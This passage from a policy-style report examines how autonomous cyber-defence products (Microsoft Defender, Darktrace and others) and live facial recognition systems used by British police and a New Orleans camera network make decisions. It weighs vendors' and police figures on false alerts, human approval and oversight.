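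Microsoft first runs a new detector in audit mode, where it can compare the detector's hits with what really happened, and then deploys it in stages. It describes a continuing cycle of engineering and validation with no single fixed release, which this report classes as frequent retraining. A company that tested the product in spring may therefore have different detectors by autumn.

The actions differ in how much they interrupt:

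- *Containing a device* blocks communication between it and the other machines that Defender protects.
- *Isolating a device*, which Microsoft still offers only as a preview, cuts most of the device's own network traffic but keeps its link to the security services. The isolation is limited in time.
- *Containing a user* stops the account from reaching protected devices but does not disable it elsewhere.
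- *Disabling a user* suspends the account itself.

For machines that a company depends on, Microsoft says it uses more specific blocks in order to avoid lost productivity.

Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo every automatic action. Its guidance on false positives in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the part of the product that runs on computers, is slightly more cautious, saying that staff can undo most kinds of remediation. The actions it lists as irreversible are those an analyst takes through Live Response, a remote session on the affected machine. This division is sensible because a person starts each Live Response action. Undoing a containment restores the connection, but the employee has still lost the hours spent locked out.

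### Learning what is normal on a network

Microsoft's detectors learn from attacks and incidents across many customers, while software from the British company Darktrace learns how each device on a customer's own network normally behaves. Darktrace calls this baseline the "pattern of life", and its software is the clearest deployed case of baseline updating.

Darktrace's brochure *self-learning AI For the modern network* lists some of the tests its software applies to a connection. The software checks whether the connection is unusual for the device, whether the device has a suspicious ratio of file reads to writes, whether the traffic looks like a network scan, and whether the device contacts an outside server at irregular intervals, as infected machines often do. In the brochure's example, two of three events need no action, and the software responds to the third by blocking connections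 through one port for three hours.

Darktrace's product page describes responses of increasing severity. The mildest blocks only connections that match the suspicious one, such as all file transfers from a device through a particular port. The software can also restrict the device to its usual activity, or to that of similar devices. Stronger responses block all of the device's outgoing or incoming traffic, and the strongest quarantines the device. The choice depends on the type and severity of the suspected threat.

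A Darktrace blog post describes a device that received a connection from a malicious address in the early hours of 27 April 2025, followed by a ZIP file and a suspicious request to an outside domain. The software restricted the device to its usual activity, or "pattern of life", for 30 minutes. An engineer using the device during that time could have continued routine tasks but not started an unfamiliar one.

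A case from August 2022 shows what can happen when the software has to wait for approval. The customer, somewhere in the Asia-Pacific region, had set it to human confirmation mode, in which a person must approve each action. Darktrace (2022) published the log:

| Local time, 15 August | Event |
|---|---|
| About midnight | An outsider logs in to an exposed device |
| 6:07 | The device downloads a ZIP file from a site seen only once before on the network |
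| 6:36 | The software proposes to block the device's outgoing connections for an hour, but nobody approves |
| 6:59 | The device downloads two malicious programs disguised as text files |
| 7:01 to 7:04 | The device repeatedly tries to reach the attackers' servers |
| 8:54 | Staff quarantine the device |

A block that began at 6:36 would have stopped the downloads at 6:59, but it would have expired at 7:36, 78 minutes before staff acted. The outsider had already found a way in and could have tried again, so the log supports a weaker claim than Darktrace's statement that the block would have "entirely prevented" the attack. To prevent it, the software would have had to block the device again, or an employee would have had to arrive before the first block expired. Darktrace also says that the customer's firewall seems to have stopped the connections to the attackers' servers, so the delay may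 have done little harm.

Software that relies on a baseline needs the customer to manage its systems well. BTW Media, an outside critic, argues that Darktrace's approach is fragile where a company does not know what devices it owns, manages changes poorly or already has too many alerts. For example, if a company moves its payroll to a new server on a Sunday night without telling the security team, dozens of machines will contact an unfamiliar server at an unusual hour and send it large files. This would look much like an intruder copying data.

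### The settings that customers control

Customers of all three products make most of their decisions before anything happens.

| | Cloudflare's flood filter | Microsoft's attack disruption | Darktrace's autonomous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does a human decide? | In advance, by setting sensitivity and action | In advance, through exclusions and automation levels | In advance, or before each action in confirmation mode |
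| What changes while it runs? | Temporary blocking rules (reaction) | Detectors, when Microsoft releases new ones (retraining) | The picture of normal behaviour (baseline updating) |
| Who can stop it? | The customer, by lowering the sensitivity | Security staff, by undoing the action | Security staff, and otherwise the time limit |
| Who checks afterwards? | The customer, from logs | The customer's analysts and Microsoft's experts | The customer's analysts, in some cases with Darktrace's |

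Darktrace's customers can choose the times, devices and events for which the software may act alone. A company might require human approval ("confirmation mode") during office hours and allow autonomy at night. According to Darktrace, many organisations start in confirmation mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. The motoring club AAA Washington says on Darktrace's website that it began with confirmation because it was "naturally risk-averse".

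Field Effect, another security company, offers four response policies, called off, limited, balanced and aggressive. Its *Active Response* describes an online account that has a 50% chance of having been compromised. Under one of the policies, an analyst reviews the case during business hours and, if the customer has not acknowledged the alert, treats that as permission to lock the account by hand.

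Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that a senior administrator can exempt particular accounts, internet addresses and groups of devices from automatic responses. Each device group has one of five automation levels, ranging from full automation, through three kinds of partial approval, to no automated response. To opt out altogether, a customer must open a support case and give a reason. The customer then still receives alerts, but the software takes no automatic action.

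Microsoft advises against exempting machines from automatic defences because an attacker can use one of them. This is sound advice for most laptops, but it is harder to follow for a server that runs a hospital's drug records. Blocking that server by mistake may harm patients, though missing an intruder may harm more of them.

When Defender has acted in an incident, it marks the incident with a tag and a yellow banner for review. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* also gives analysts queries for finding every contained device and user in the event records. The query for disabled accounts finds any account that one of the organisation's central sign-in servers has disabled, so an analyst may have to separate the automatic cases from the rest.

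### How often security teams allow autonomy

The best-known figure on how many security teams let software act alone comes from a survey, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). AimPoint Group, a research firm, ran it online in October and November 2025 for Darktrace, which sells autonomous response products. The respondents were 1,540 security leaders and practitioners, mostly managers or executives, in 14 countries, all at organisations with at least 500 people.

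Respondents chose the level of AI autonomy in their security operations centre, the team that monitors alerts and handles incidents. The figures are percentages, and CISOs are chief information security officers.

| Level of autonomy | All | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
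| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70 | 75 | 71 | 61 | 58 |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13 | 5 | 12 | 25 | 27 |
| None: AI plays no role in decisions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Not sure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

About one in six teams whose AI can act at all lets it do so without approval. *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* (Bali, 2026), a Darktrace guide for buyers, reports this result as 14% who allow "autonomous actions without human approval".

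Respondents chose one level of autonomy for their whole team, but most teams have several. A team may let software quarantine a suspicious e-mail automatically but require approval before it isolates a server. This team fits the survey's definition of "high", since its AI takes some remediation actions alone, but a respondent thinking of the server would choose "medium". Respondents may also not count older automation, such as a flood filter, as AI. For both reasons, 14% probably underestimates the share of teams that let some software block something without approval.

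Darktrace also advertises that 85% of its customers deploy detection and autonomous response in parallel. This is consistent with the survey, because the figure covers only Darktrace customers, and a company that has installed autonomous response may still run it in confirmation mode.

Executives reported high autonomy twice as often as threat analysts did. Darktrace suspects that leaders overestimate how advanced their organisations' technology is, while practitioners are more realistic. The two groups may also work at different companies, since the published figures do not compare executives and analysts within the same company. Analysts may also be unaware of a setting that someone else chose, particularly if the software acts unless the company opts out, as Microsoft's product does.

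The groups also differ in size. Operators, analysts and incident responders made up 8% of the sample, or about 123 people. If these are the "threat analysts" in the results, the 9% with high autonomy are about eleven people. The published shares for the roles add up to 112%, and Darktrace does not explain why.

Of the respondents, 74% said they were limiting the autonomy of AI until it could explain its outputs better, yet 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Perhaps people want a better explanation before they let software act than before they take its advice. But the survey result also suits Darktrace, which presents explainability as one of its strengths.

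### AI agents that investigate alerts and propose repairs

The products described so far choose from a short list of actions. Sellers now also offer AI agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out using other software. In the Darktrace survey, 67% of respondents said their security tools included them. Only 14% reported high autonomy, so most of these agents presumably investigate, recommend actions or wait for approval.

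Investigation is the more established use. Darktrace sells Cyber AI Analyst, which examines alerts, tests possible explanations and writes reports for human analysts. Based on its internal research, the company claims that the product "typically" gives a security team "up to" 50,000 extra hours of analysis a year, which would be the work of more than 25 full-time employees. Readers can't tell from this wording whether 50,000 hours is the usual result or the best one.

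An agent that investigates alerts does less direct harm than one that blocks activity, but it influences which alerts people see. If it wrongly closes an alert as harmless, an analyst may never look at it. A team that requires approval for every block may still let the agent decide which alerts deserve attention.

Agents that repair flaws have moved from announcement to sale within months. In July 2026 Microsoft introduced Project Perception, in which red agents simulate attacks, blue agents detect and investigate them, and green agents fix weaknesses. Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* described a private preview for selected customers. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) reported that the system was in public preview by 3 August and raised questions about the agents' permissions and accuracy. On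 19 November Darktrace, a Microsoft partner, wrote that the product had become generally available that week. This means customers can buy it, but it doesn't show how many have or how well the repairs work.

People still approve the steps that matter most. Forrester says that a green agent can write a repair and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that programmers can inspect before they accept it. In *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, the industry analyst Montenegro (2026) observed at the launch that the product's value lay in autonomous action, but that Microsoft was keeping a human in the loop there for now. Darktrace likewise said in its November post that security teams set the limits and approve high-impact actions. How much protection this gives depends on which actions a customer counts as high-impact, and on whether programmers read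 the proposed repairs carefully once the agents submit dozens a week.

### What the operators' figures leave out

Cloudflare's figure of 18.2 million includes only attacks that it stopped. NETSCOUT reports that internet providers filtered 23.12% of the attacks it observed, which leaves about 7 million unfiltered in six months, though other services may have stopped some of these closer to the target. Neither company's figure gives the share of all attacks that automatic defences stop.

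Counts of actions are also poor evidence of whether the actions were right. Darktrace quotes an American municipality where the software responded autonomously to 58% of incidents and saved 4,316 hours of work. Any responses that interrupted legitimate business would still count towards the 58%, and the hours employees lost as a result would not be subtracted from the saving.

Sellers also choose which cases to publish. In another post, Darktrace describes a break-in to online accounts that escalated because the customer had not put autonomous response in active mode. As with the 2022 case, readers have only the seller's word for what would have happened if the software had acted. Sellers have little reason to publish cases in which the software cut off a healthy machine, and customers would probably not want to publish them either.

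Independent tests can fill only part of the gap. MITRE, an American non-profit, stages known attack techniques against security products and publishes what each product detected. The examiners know about every attack, so they can count the ones a product missed. But a test lasting a few days cannot measure how often a product would interrupt ordinary work at a hospital over a year. Measuring that would require a customer's logs of every automatic block and an honest judgement of whether each one was justified. Microsoft's 99% figure comes from data of this sort, and only Microsoft has the full set.

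### When a wrong block does more harm than a late one

When Microsoft introduced its automatic actions, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* noted that a mistake could be as disruptive as a real attack and that the company was therefore proceeding cautiously. Security software can do damage on a large scale, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024, although that was a failed release and not a wrong decision to block.

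A simple calculation shows what the argument turns on. Let *p* be the probability that the software's suspicion is right. Let *B* be the damage that it prevents by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the damage that a wrong block does before somebody lifts it. On average, acting at once is better if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equally *C*/*B* < *p*/(1 − *p*).

Automatic action is worthwhile if wrong blocks do less damage in total than right ones prevent. If 99% of blocks are right, as Microsoft claims, a wrong block can do up to 99 times as much damage as a right one prevents. At Field Effect's 50%, a wrong block must do less damage than a right one prevents, and at 1% it must do less than 1/99 as much.

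*B* is large when the attacker is fast. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for them, may spread through a network while an analyst is still reading the first alert. *B* is small when a person would have acted within a minute or two. *C* varies even more. An employee whose laptop is wrongly isolated loses a morning of work, but wrongly isolating a controller may halt a production line, and hospital staff might lose sight of test results in the middle of treatment. The 99% precision is an average over all customers and machines, so it can't settle whether automatic isolation is justified on a hospital ward, where a mistake can do far more harm than on an office laptop.

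Sellers reply that their products take narrow, reversible actions, which in effect makes *C* small. Darktrace argues that quarantining a device is rarely the best response. Blocking one port for an hour lets a machine continue most of its work, and restricting the machine to its normal behaviour, or "pattern of life", interferes even less, at least on an ordinary day.

The reply is weaker in an emergency. When a hospital's main server fails, staff switch to a backup, and ward computers suddenly connect to a machine they have never used. A contractor may log in from home at three in the morning to restart a factory's cooling system. These actions are legitimate and urgent, but software that permits only normal behaviour is especially likely to obstruct them because they are so unusual. An administrator can reduce the risk by exempting the backup server in advance or by rehearsing the switch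 so that it becomes part of the baseline, but only if somebody has anticipated the emergency.

Letting the system block devices on its own at night raises a similar problem. A company allows it because nobody is at work to approve a block, but nobody is there to lift a mistaken one either. A time limit helps by ending a mistaken block even if nobody has noticed it, but it also ends a correct one. In the 2022 case, a one-hour block would have released the infected device well before the first employee dealt with it, while a three-hour block would have lasted until 9:36, long enough for staff to take over. If the device had been healthy and important, the three-hour block would have kept it offline for two hours longer than the one-hour block.

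## Police statistics and independent tests of live facial recognition

British police publish figures, including counts of their own mistakes, that sellers of cyber defences mostly keep private. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) lists every deployment of live facial recognition with its alerts, false alerts and arrests. These lists don't include the share of people on a watchlist whom the cameras miss. Independent testers have measured that share by putting actors' photographs on a watchlist and sending the actors past the cameras.

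### From a passing face to a stop

According to POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology, the software finds a face in the video and turns its features into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with those of the watchlist images and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches the threshold the police have set, officers near the camera receive an alert. If none does, the software deletes the passer-by's image.

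The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes two alerts during a deployment in Victoria, central London. The first, sent to an officer in the control van, concerned restrictions a court had imposed on a man, not an arrest warrant. Officers on the street questioned him briefly and let him go. Half an hour later, officers stopped a second man, handcuffed him and took him into custody. A human was in the loop for both stops.

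Raising the match threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people who are on the watchlist. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, measured this trade-off for the algorithm that Essex Police uses. The laboratory ran the test with 180,000 watchlist images, then scaled the false-alert rate down to match a more realistic watchlist of 18,000.

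| Threshold | People on the watchlist whom the software recognised | False alerts in the test | Expected false-alert rate with 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 cut false alerts from 48 to two, but the software also missed another 7% of the people it should have found. A watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts, because each added image is another face that a passer-by might resemble. The software still recognises the people on the list about as often as before.

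During a deployment, the system can adapt only by reacting, though officers can load a different watchlist or change the threshold. A threshold set for one supplier's algorithm doesn't carry over to another's. The Met uses an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC and sets its threshold at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How long the cameras run

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October, most of them two to six hours long. The longest lasted ten hours, at an event in west London on 31 August. The officers assigned to make stops leave when the van's shift ends.

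The Met attached 15 cameras to street furniture in Croydon, south London, in October 2025. It said it would switch them on only when officers were there for an operation, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. Officers can monitor the cameras remotely, without a van. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 24 operations in six months and 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes. That implies about 100 hours of scanning, so the "permanent" cameras were on for roughly 2% of the time.

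That limit is a matter of policy, as nothing in the published description of the equipment would prevent the Met from leaving the cameras on. In New Orleans, a private network searched for wanted faces around the clock. If the Croydon cameras ran all night, alerts would go unanswered unless officers were on call. The Met planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

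### One false alert in 300,000 faces

The Met's best-known results cover September 2024 to September 2025, when cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false. The British Transport Police, which polices the railways, ran a trial at London stations. By June 2026 it had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but its figures come from the police.

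| Operation | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Met, January to October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | at least 174 | 1 | 0.0002% | at most 0.6% |
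| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The Met's list gives no totals, so the second row is the sum of its entries. The second row also includes part of the Croydon pilot. The number of alerts in Croydon is based on the assumption that there was at least one for each arrest.

Per face scanned, the railway trial was as accurate as the Met's cameras. But the share of alerts that are false also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past, just as the share of wrong blocks on a computer network depends on the number of real attacks. The Met's cameras produced a correct alert for about every 1,450 faces. At that rate, the railway police would have had more than 220 correct alerts by June, so chance can't explain why they had none. They may have used a much shorter watchlist, few wanted people may travel through those stations, or the cameras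 may have missed the wanted people who did.

A single false alert is also weak evidence of how often false alerts occur. If the true rate had been five times the observed rate, the trial would still have produced one false alert or none about 4% of the time. By the end of September, the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

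The Met's annual report for 2025–26 would normally have come out in the autumn, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* noted on 5 November that the Met had not published it. The Met's list of deployments is a fair substitute, though it contains errors. For a deployment in Uxbridge with one false alert among 12,308 faces, it gives a rate of 0.00008%, which is a hundred times too low. For King's Cross on 16 May, it records three alerts and three arrests but does not classify any of the alerts as true or false.

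A larger uncertainty comes from about 50 alerts that the Met calls "true" but "unconfirmed". For most of them, it records no arrest, other outcome or decision to take no action, which suggests that officers never spoke to the person. If all of these alerts were false, the false share of the 2026 alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, which is still low. The real figure is probably much closer to 0.6%.

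### What officers did with alerts in 2019 and since

When the Met first tried the technology, most of its alerts were wrong. Two academics, Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray, observed six of the trials. The University of Essex's *Report on the police use of facial recognition technology identifies significant concerns* calls the access the Met gave them unprecedented. They could confirm only eight of the 42 matches in their findings as correct, according to the University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019).

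Officers reviewed each match before anyone acted on it. They dismissed 16 of the 42 matches and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been misidentified. The officers' review therefore removed many of the software's errors, but most stops were still of the wrong person.

The Met gave its error rate at the time as 0.1%, while press reports of the study gave 81%. Verdict explains that both can be right, because the Met divided false matches by the number of people who passed the cameras, while the 81% is the share of matches that were false. The rate has since fallen about 300-fold by the Met's measure, to 0.0003%, and to 0.5% by the other.

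Better algorithms probably account for much of this. POST reports that the National Physical Laboratory found a "substantial improvement" in 2023. But the counts also come from different people, since two outside researchers followed each match in 2019, whereas the recent totals come from the force that made the stops.

The officers' performance may have changed less. In the ten false alerts of 2024–25, they did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). On these small numbers, officers catch about half of the false alerts before a stop, as they did in 2019, and the improvement has come from there being far fewer false alerts. The task may even have become harder, because an officer who has seen 200 correct alerts in a row has good reason to trust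 the next one. Laboratory studies also suggest that people are poor at matching strangers' faces to photographs.

In 2024 the Met's live facial recognition system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, and officers detained him. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert, but police can hold and question a person in the street without making an arrest.

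### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police began with little independent evidence about its system. According to the force's *LFR EIA* (2026), an assessment of the system's effects on equality, the supplier provided test results from two American government bodies, both dated July 2022. An earlier assessment committed the force to a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that errors would fall evenly on different groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that this figure came from a test of the NEC algorithm, whereas Essex uses one from the Israeli company Corsight.

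The force then commissioned two studies, which reached very different results. In the first, researchers at the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford. With the threshold set at 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist. False matches were extremely rare. The system was more likely to recognise men than women, and more likely to recognise Black participants than those from other ethnic groups.

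Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge study. Its list of deployments for 2025 ends on 26 August, with the 77th entry. The National Physical Laboratory's report arrived three months after the Cambridge one, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). The laboratory found that, at the same threshold of 55, the algorithm recognised 89% of the people it should have and produced false alerts for 0.017% of the others.

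The laboratory ran the algorithm on video that the Met had collected in 2022, not on video from Essex's cameras. The Met had filmed at four deployments in central London and one in Cardiff, with 401 actors and police cadets walking through the crowd. Each was to make ten passes, walking normally but not looking down at a phone. The weather was bright. The watchlist photographs met the police standard for custody pictures and were taken the same day, so ageing and new facial hair didn't affect the match.

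A real watchlist contains older pictures, and people do look at their phones. Essex's system also combines Corsight's algorithm with software from another company, Digital Barriers, and the Cambridge researchers tested everything together, including the cameras and their position in the street. In the laboratory's own tests, recognition varied with the setting, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. The 89% is therefore best read as the recognition rate the algorithm can reach with good pictures, and the 50.7% as the rate Essex got from its vans in Chelmsford.

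The laboratory's false-alert rate is based on only seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 passes, or about 0.17%, with the long watchlist. Dividing by ten for a list of 18,000 gives the published 0.017%. The seven alerts concerned only three people, and the percentages for each group imply that five of them came from one Black woman, whom the software mistook for somebody else on half of her passes. A different set of 401 people could easily have produced no false alerts or twice as many.

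The two studies also looked at different kinds of bias. A system may recognise people on the watchlist more reliably if they belong to certain groups, or it may raise more false alerts for some groups among people who are not on the watchlist. Cambridge found the first kind. The laboratory's results were similar, with 94% recognition for Black men and 86% for white men, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

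For false alerts, the laboratory called the algorithm equitable at a setting of 55 because the three people affected were too few to reveal a pattern. At 50, ten people were affected and a pattern appeared. White people had no false alerts, while the expected rate for Black women, with a list of 18,000 images, was 0.267%, or 1 in 375. College of Policing guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory judged the algorithm not equitable at 50. Some of this tendency probably remains at 55, but false alerts are so rare there that a test of this size can't detect it.

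Essex Police told Computer Weekly that the first study indicated a potential bias in the rate of correct identifications and that the second found no statistically relevant bias. The force later resumed deployments. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 22 deployments since then, with 353,000 attempted matches, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests.

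Essex reported no false alerts from 353,000 faces. At the laboratory's rate, that many faces would produce about 62 with a list of 18,000 images, or about six with a list of 1,800. Essex may use a short list, or the laboratory's rate may be higher than the rate on the street. If the vans still recognise only half the people on the list, as in the Cambridge test, about as many walked past unnoticed as triggered the 173 alerts.

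### Who approves the watchlist and who inspects the police

Under College of Policing guidance, a senior officer, normally a superintendent or above, authorises each deployment and its watchlist. This pre-authorisation determines who can trigger an alert. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports that each force compiles its list before a deployment and typically discards it afterwards.

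In London, the watchlist seems to vary little from place to place. On 30 June 2026 the Met loaded 18,128 images in Kilburn (five arrests) and 18,118 at Sloane Square (three arrests). Other deployments that day had lists of nearly the same length. The approving officer probably signs off a standing list with small daily changes rather than choosing people likely to be nearby. A shorter local list would reduce false alerts, but officers would miss wanted people from elsewhere.

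Officers who receive an alert can ignore it or ask the person for identification, and the commander can end the deployment. The officers have to decide quickly, because a person walking through a crowded street may be out of sight within a minute.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited Essex Police in November 2025, while the cameras were off, and found a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had paused using the technology because of possible accuracy and bias problems. The rating covers compliance with data protection law, not whether the system recognises the right people.

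Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* describes an audit in which the Met received the same rating. The ICO made 11 recommendations on live use. It found that the Met did not refresh its training in live facial recognition and kept no official record of who had completed it. This is a serious gap when officers' judgement is the main safeguard against a false alert, even though the ICO marked none of its recommendations on live use as urgent. Its three urgent recommendations concern searches of stored images.

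Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO's audits made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. Outsiders have trouble checking what the forces then do, since the ICO's published account of the Met audit is an 11-page summary. Computer Weekly also reported that the published results for two Welsh forces lacked detail.

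The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition. The Met's list omits how long officers held each person they stopped, the ethnicity of the people flagged, and the offences behind the arrests. The government plans to introduce a law and create a regulator with the power to halt deployments.

### Arrests, crime and suspicion

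Police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. The Met says the technology has contributed to more than 3,000 arrests since 2024 and that over 2,000 of those arrested have appeared in court, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's head of facial recognition, describes a convicted paedophile whom the system identified while he was holding hands with an eight-year-old girl. The man, whom officers on an ordinary patrol would probably have walked past, went back to prison.

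Critics such as Big Brother Watch (2025) reply that most people flagged in 2024–25 were not wanted for arrest, and the totals support this, with 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts. At Tooting on 26 March 2026, the Met recorded 15 correct alerts, two arrests and 12 cases in which officers took no action. The police answer that watchlists also include people under court restrictions, whom officers may check and let go. Such a check can prevent a crime, as the case of the paedophile suggests, but an alert that ends in no action is poor evidence that a crime was prevented.

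The Met also credits the Croydon cameras with a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. This comparison is weak because the Met chose Croydon for its high crime, and unusually high crime often falls anyway. A better test would compare Croydon with similar town centres that had no cameras. In Essex, the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch. Both findings may be right, since the Croydon cameras stay in view and offenders can't easily tell when they are off.

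The dispute over race is the hardest to settle from the published figures. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were on people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Met says in BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* that ten is a very small sample and that the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If half were, chance alone would put at least eight of ten false alerts on Black people about 5% of the time, which is roughly the usual cut-off for significance. If fewer than half were, the imbalance would normally count as significant.

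Even a significant result wouldn't prove that the algorithm is at fault. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met attributes the overall imbalance in whom it flags to where it deploys the cameras. The watchlist can also create an imbalance, because a list with more Black faces offers more chances of a false match with a Black passer-by. The cause makes little difference to the person whom officers stop. The police could help narrow down the cause by publishing the ethnic make-up of each watchlist and an estimate of each crowd's.

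Some critics object to the scanning however accurate it becomes, arguing that it treats everyone in the street as a suspect. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, asks Londoners to tell the government that they don't want it. The police reply that the software deletes a passer-by's template almost at once if it finds no match. This addresses the worry that police will build up a record of people's movements, but not the objection to the check itself. In one year, police scanned more than three million faces in London, which led to 962 arrests. In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's policy by Thompson and Big Brother Watch.

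## Leaks, court records and reverse engineering of round-the-clock surveillance

A private camera network in New Orleans ran day and night, unlike the police cameras in London, and for two years the public did not know that officers were receiving its alerts. Reporters uncovered the arrangement through court records, police reports and e-mails. A human rights group learned how a police platform in Xinjiang, China, worked by reverse engineering its app. In Atlanta, an audit of search records revealed questionable uses of licence-plate readers.

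### A private camera network in New Orleans

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. It collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). About 200 of them, mainly in and around the French Quarter, can recognise faces. Lagarde told Axios that live recognition began in 2022. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) dates the start to early 2023, after he spent an $87,000 bequest on new cameras.

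The software compares passing faces with a watchlist, as the London vans do. When it found a likely match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The officers looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest. A human was in the loop for the arrest, but nobody had to review the match before the alert went out.

Police could not add people to the watchlist or remove them. Lagarde and another supervisor enter people whom the authorities have publicly named as wanted for a felony. Lagarde also tracks others on his own initiative because they appear to be involved in serious crime, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). A private citizen therefore gives the advance approval that a superintendent gives in London.

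The size of the list is uncertain. Lagarde's "hot lists" held about 250 people in December 2025, but in 2023 Project NOLA wrote that its database contained more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". The larger figure may include everyone the software can identify, and the smaller one only those who would set off an alert. If all 30,000 could set off an alert, the system would produce about 120 times as many false alerts as it would with 250.

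The only documented way the system adapts is by reacting to its input, though Lagarde can change the watchlist by hand at any time. He calls the software a proprietary "mashup of multiple algorithms" and won't name the maker of his equipment, so outsiders can't tell when the system starts using a retrained version.

### What the rules required and what reporters found

In July 2022 the New Orleans city council voted 4–2 to relax its 2020 ban on facial recognition (Bosch, 2022, *New Orleans Approves Facial Recognition After Banning the Software in 2020*). The new ordinance let detectives use the technology to investigate violent crime by sending a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge. The police manual, *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (New Orleans Police Department, 2022), added checks. Except in an emergency, the officer had to certify under oath that other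 reasonable ways of identifying the person had failed. A match alone did not justify a stop.

The Washington Post compared these rules with police reports, court files and Project NOLA's own Facebook posts.

| | Oversight on paper | Oversight found |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Searches for specific suspects in violent crimes, never general surveillance | Cameras checked everyone who passed, and at least four people arrested faced only non-violent charges |
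| Approval | A supervisor approves each request | Alerts went directly to officers |
| Checking the match | At least two trained examiners must agree | Officers did a quick check of their own |
| Records | Police document each use and report to the council | Most of the detailed arrest records did not mention the match, and the reports to the council left out every case |

In one 2024 case, a detective looking for a man who had snatched a mobile phone gave Lagarde stills from the city's cameras. Lagarde searched older footage for the man's clothing, found a clearer view of his face and used it to get a possible name. The detective then found photographs on social media that matched the man's appearance and tattoos, and obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist. A few days later a camera recognised him in the French Quarter, and officers arrested him. He pleaded guilty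 to theft.

The detective had independent evidence, and the match was probably right. But the police wrote in their report only that Lagarde had helped to identify the man, leaving out the face recognition and the live alert. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about a match can't challenge it. Police sergeant David Barnes replied that the detective had asked only for videos of the suspect, and that Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role in a case.

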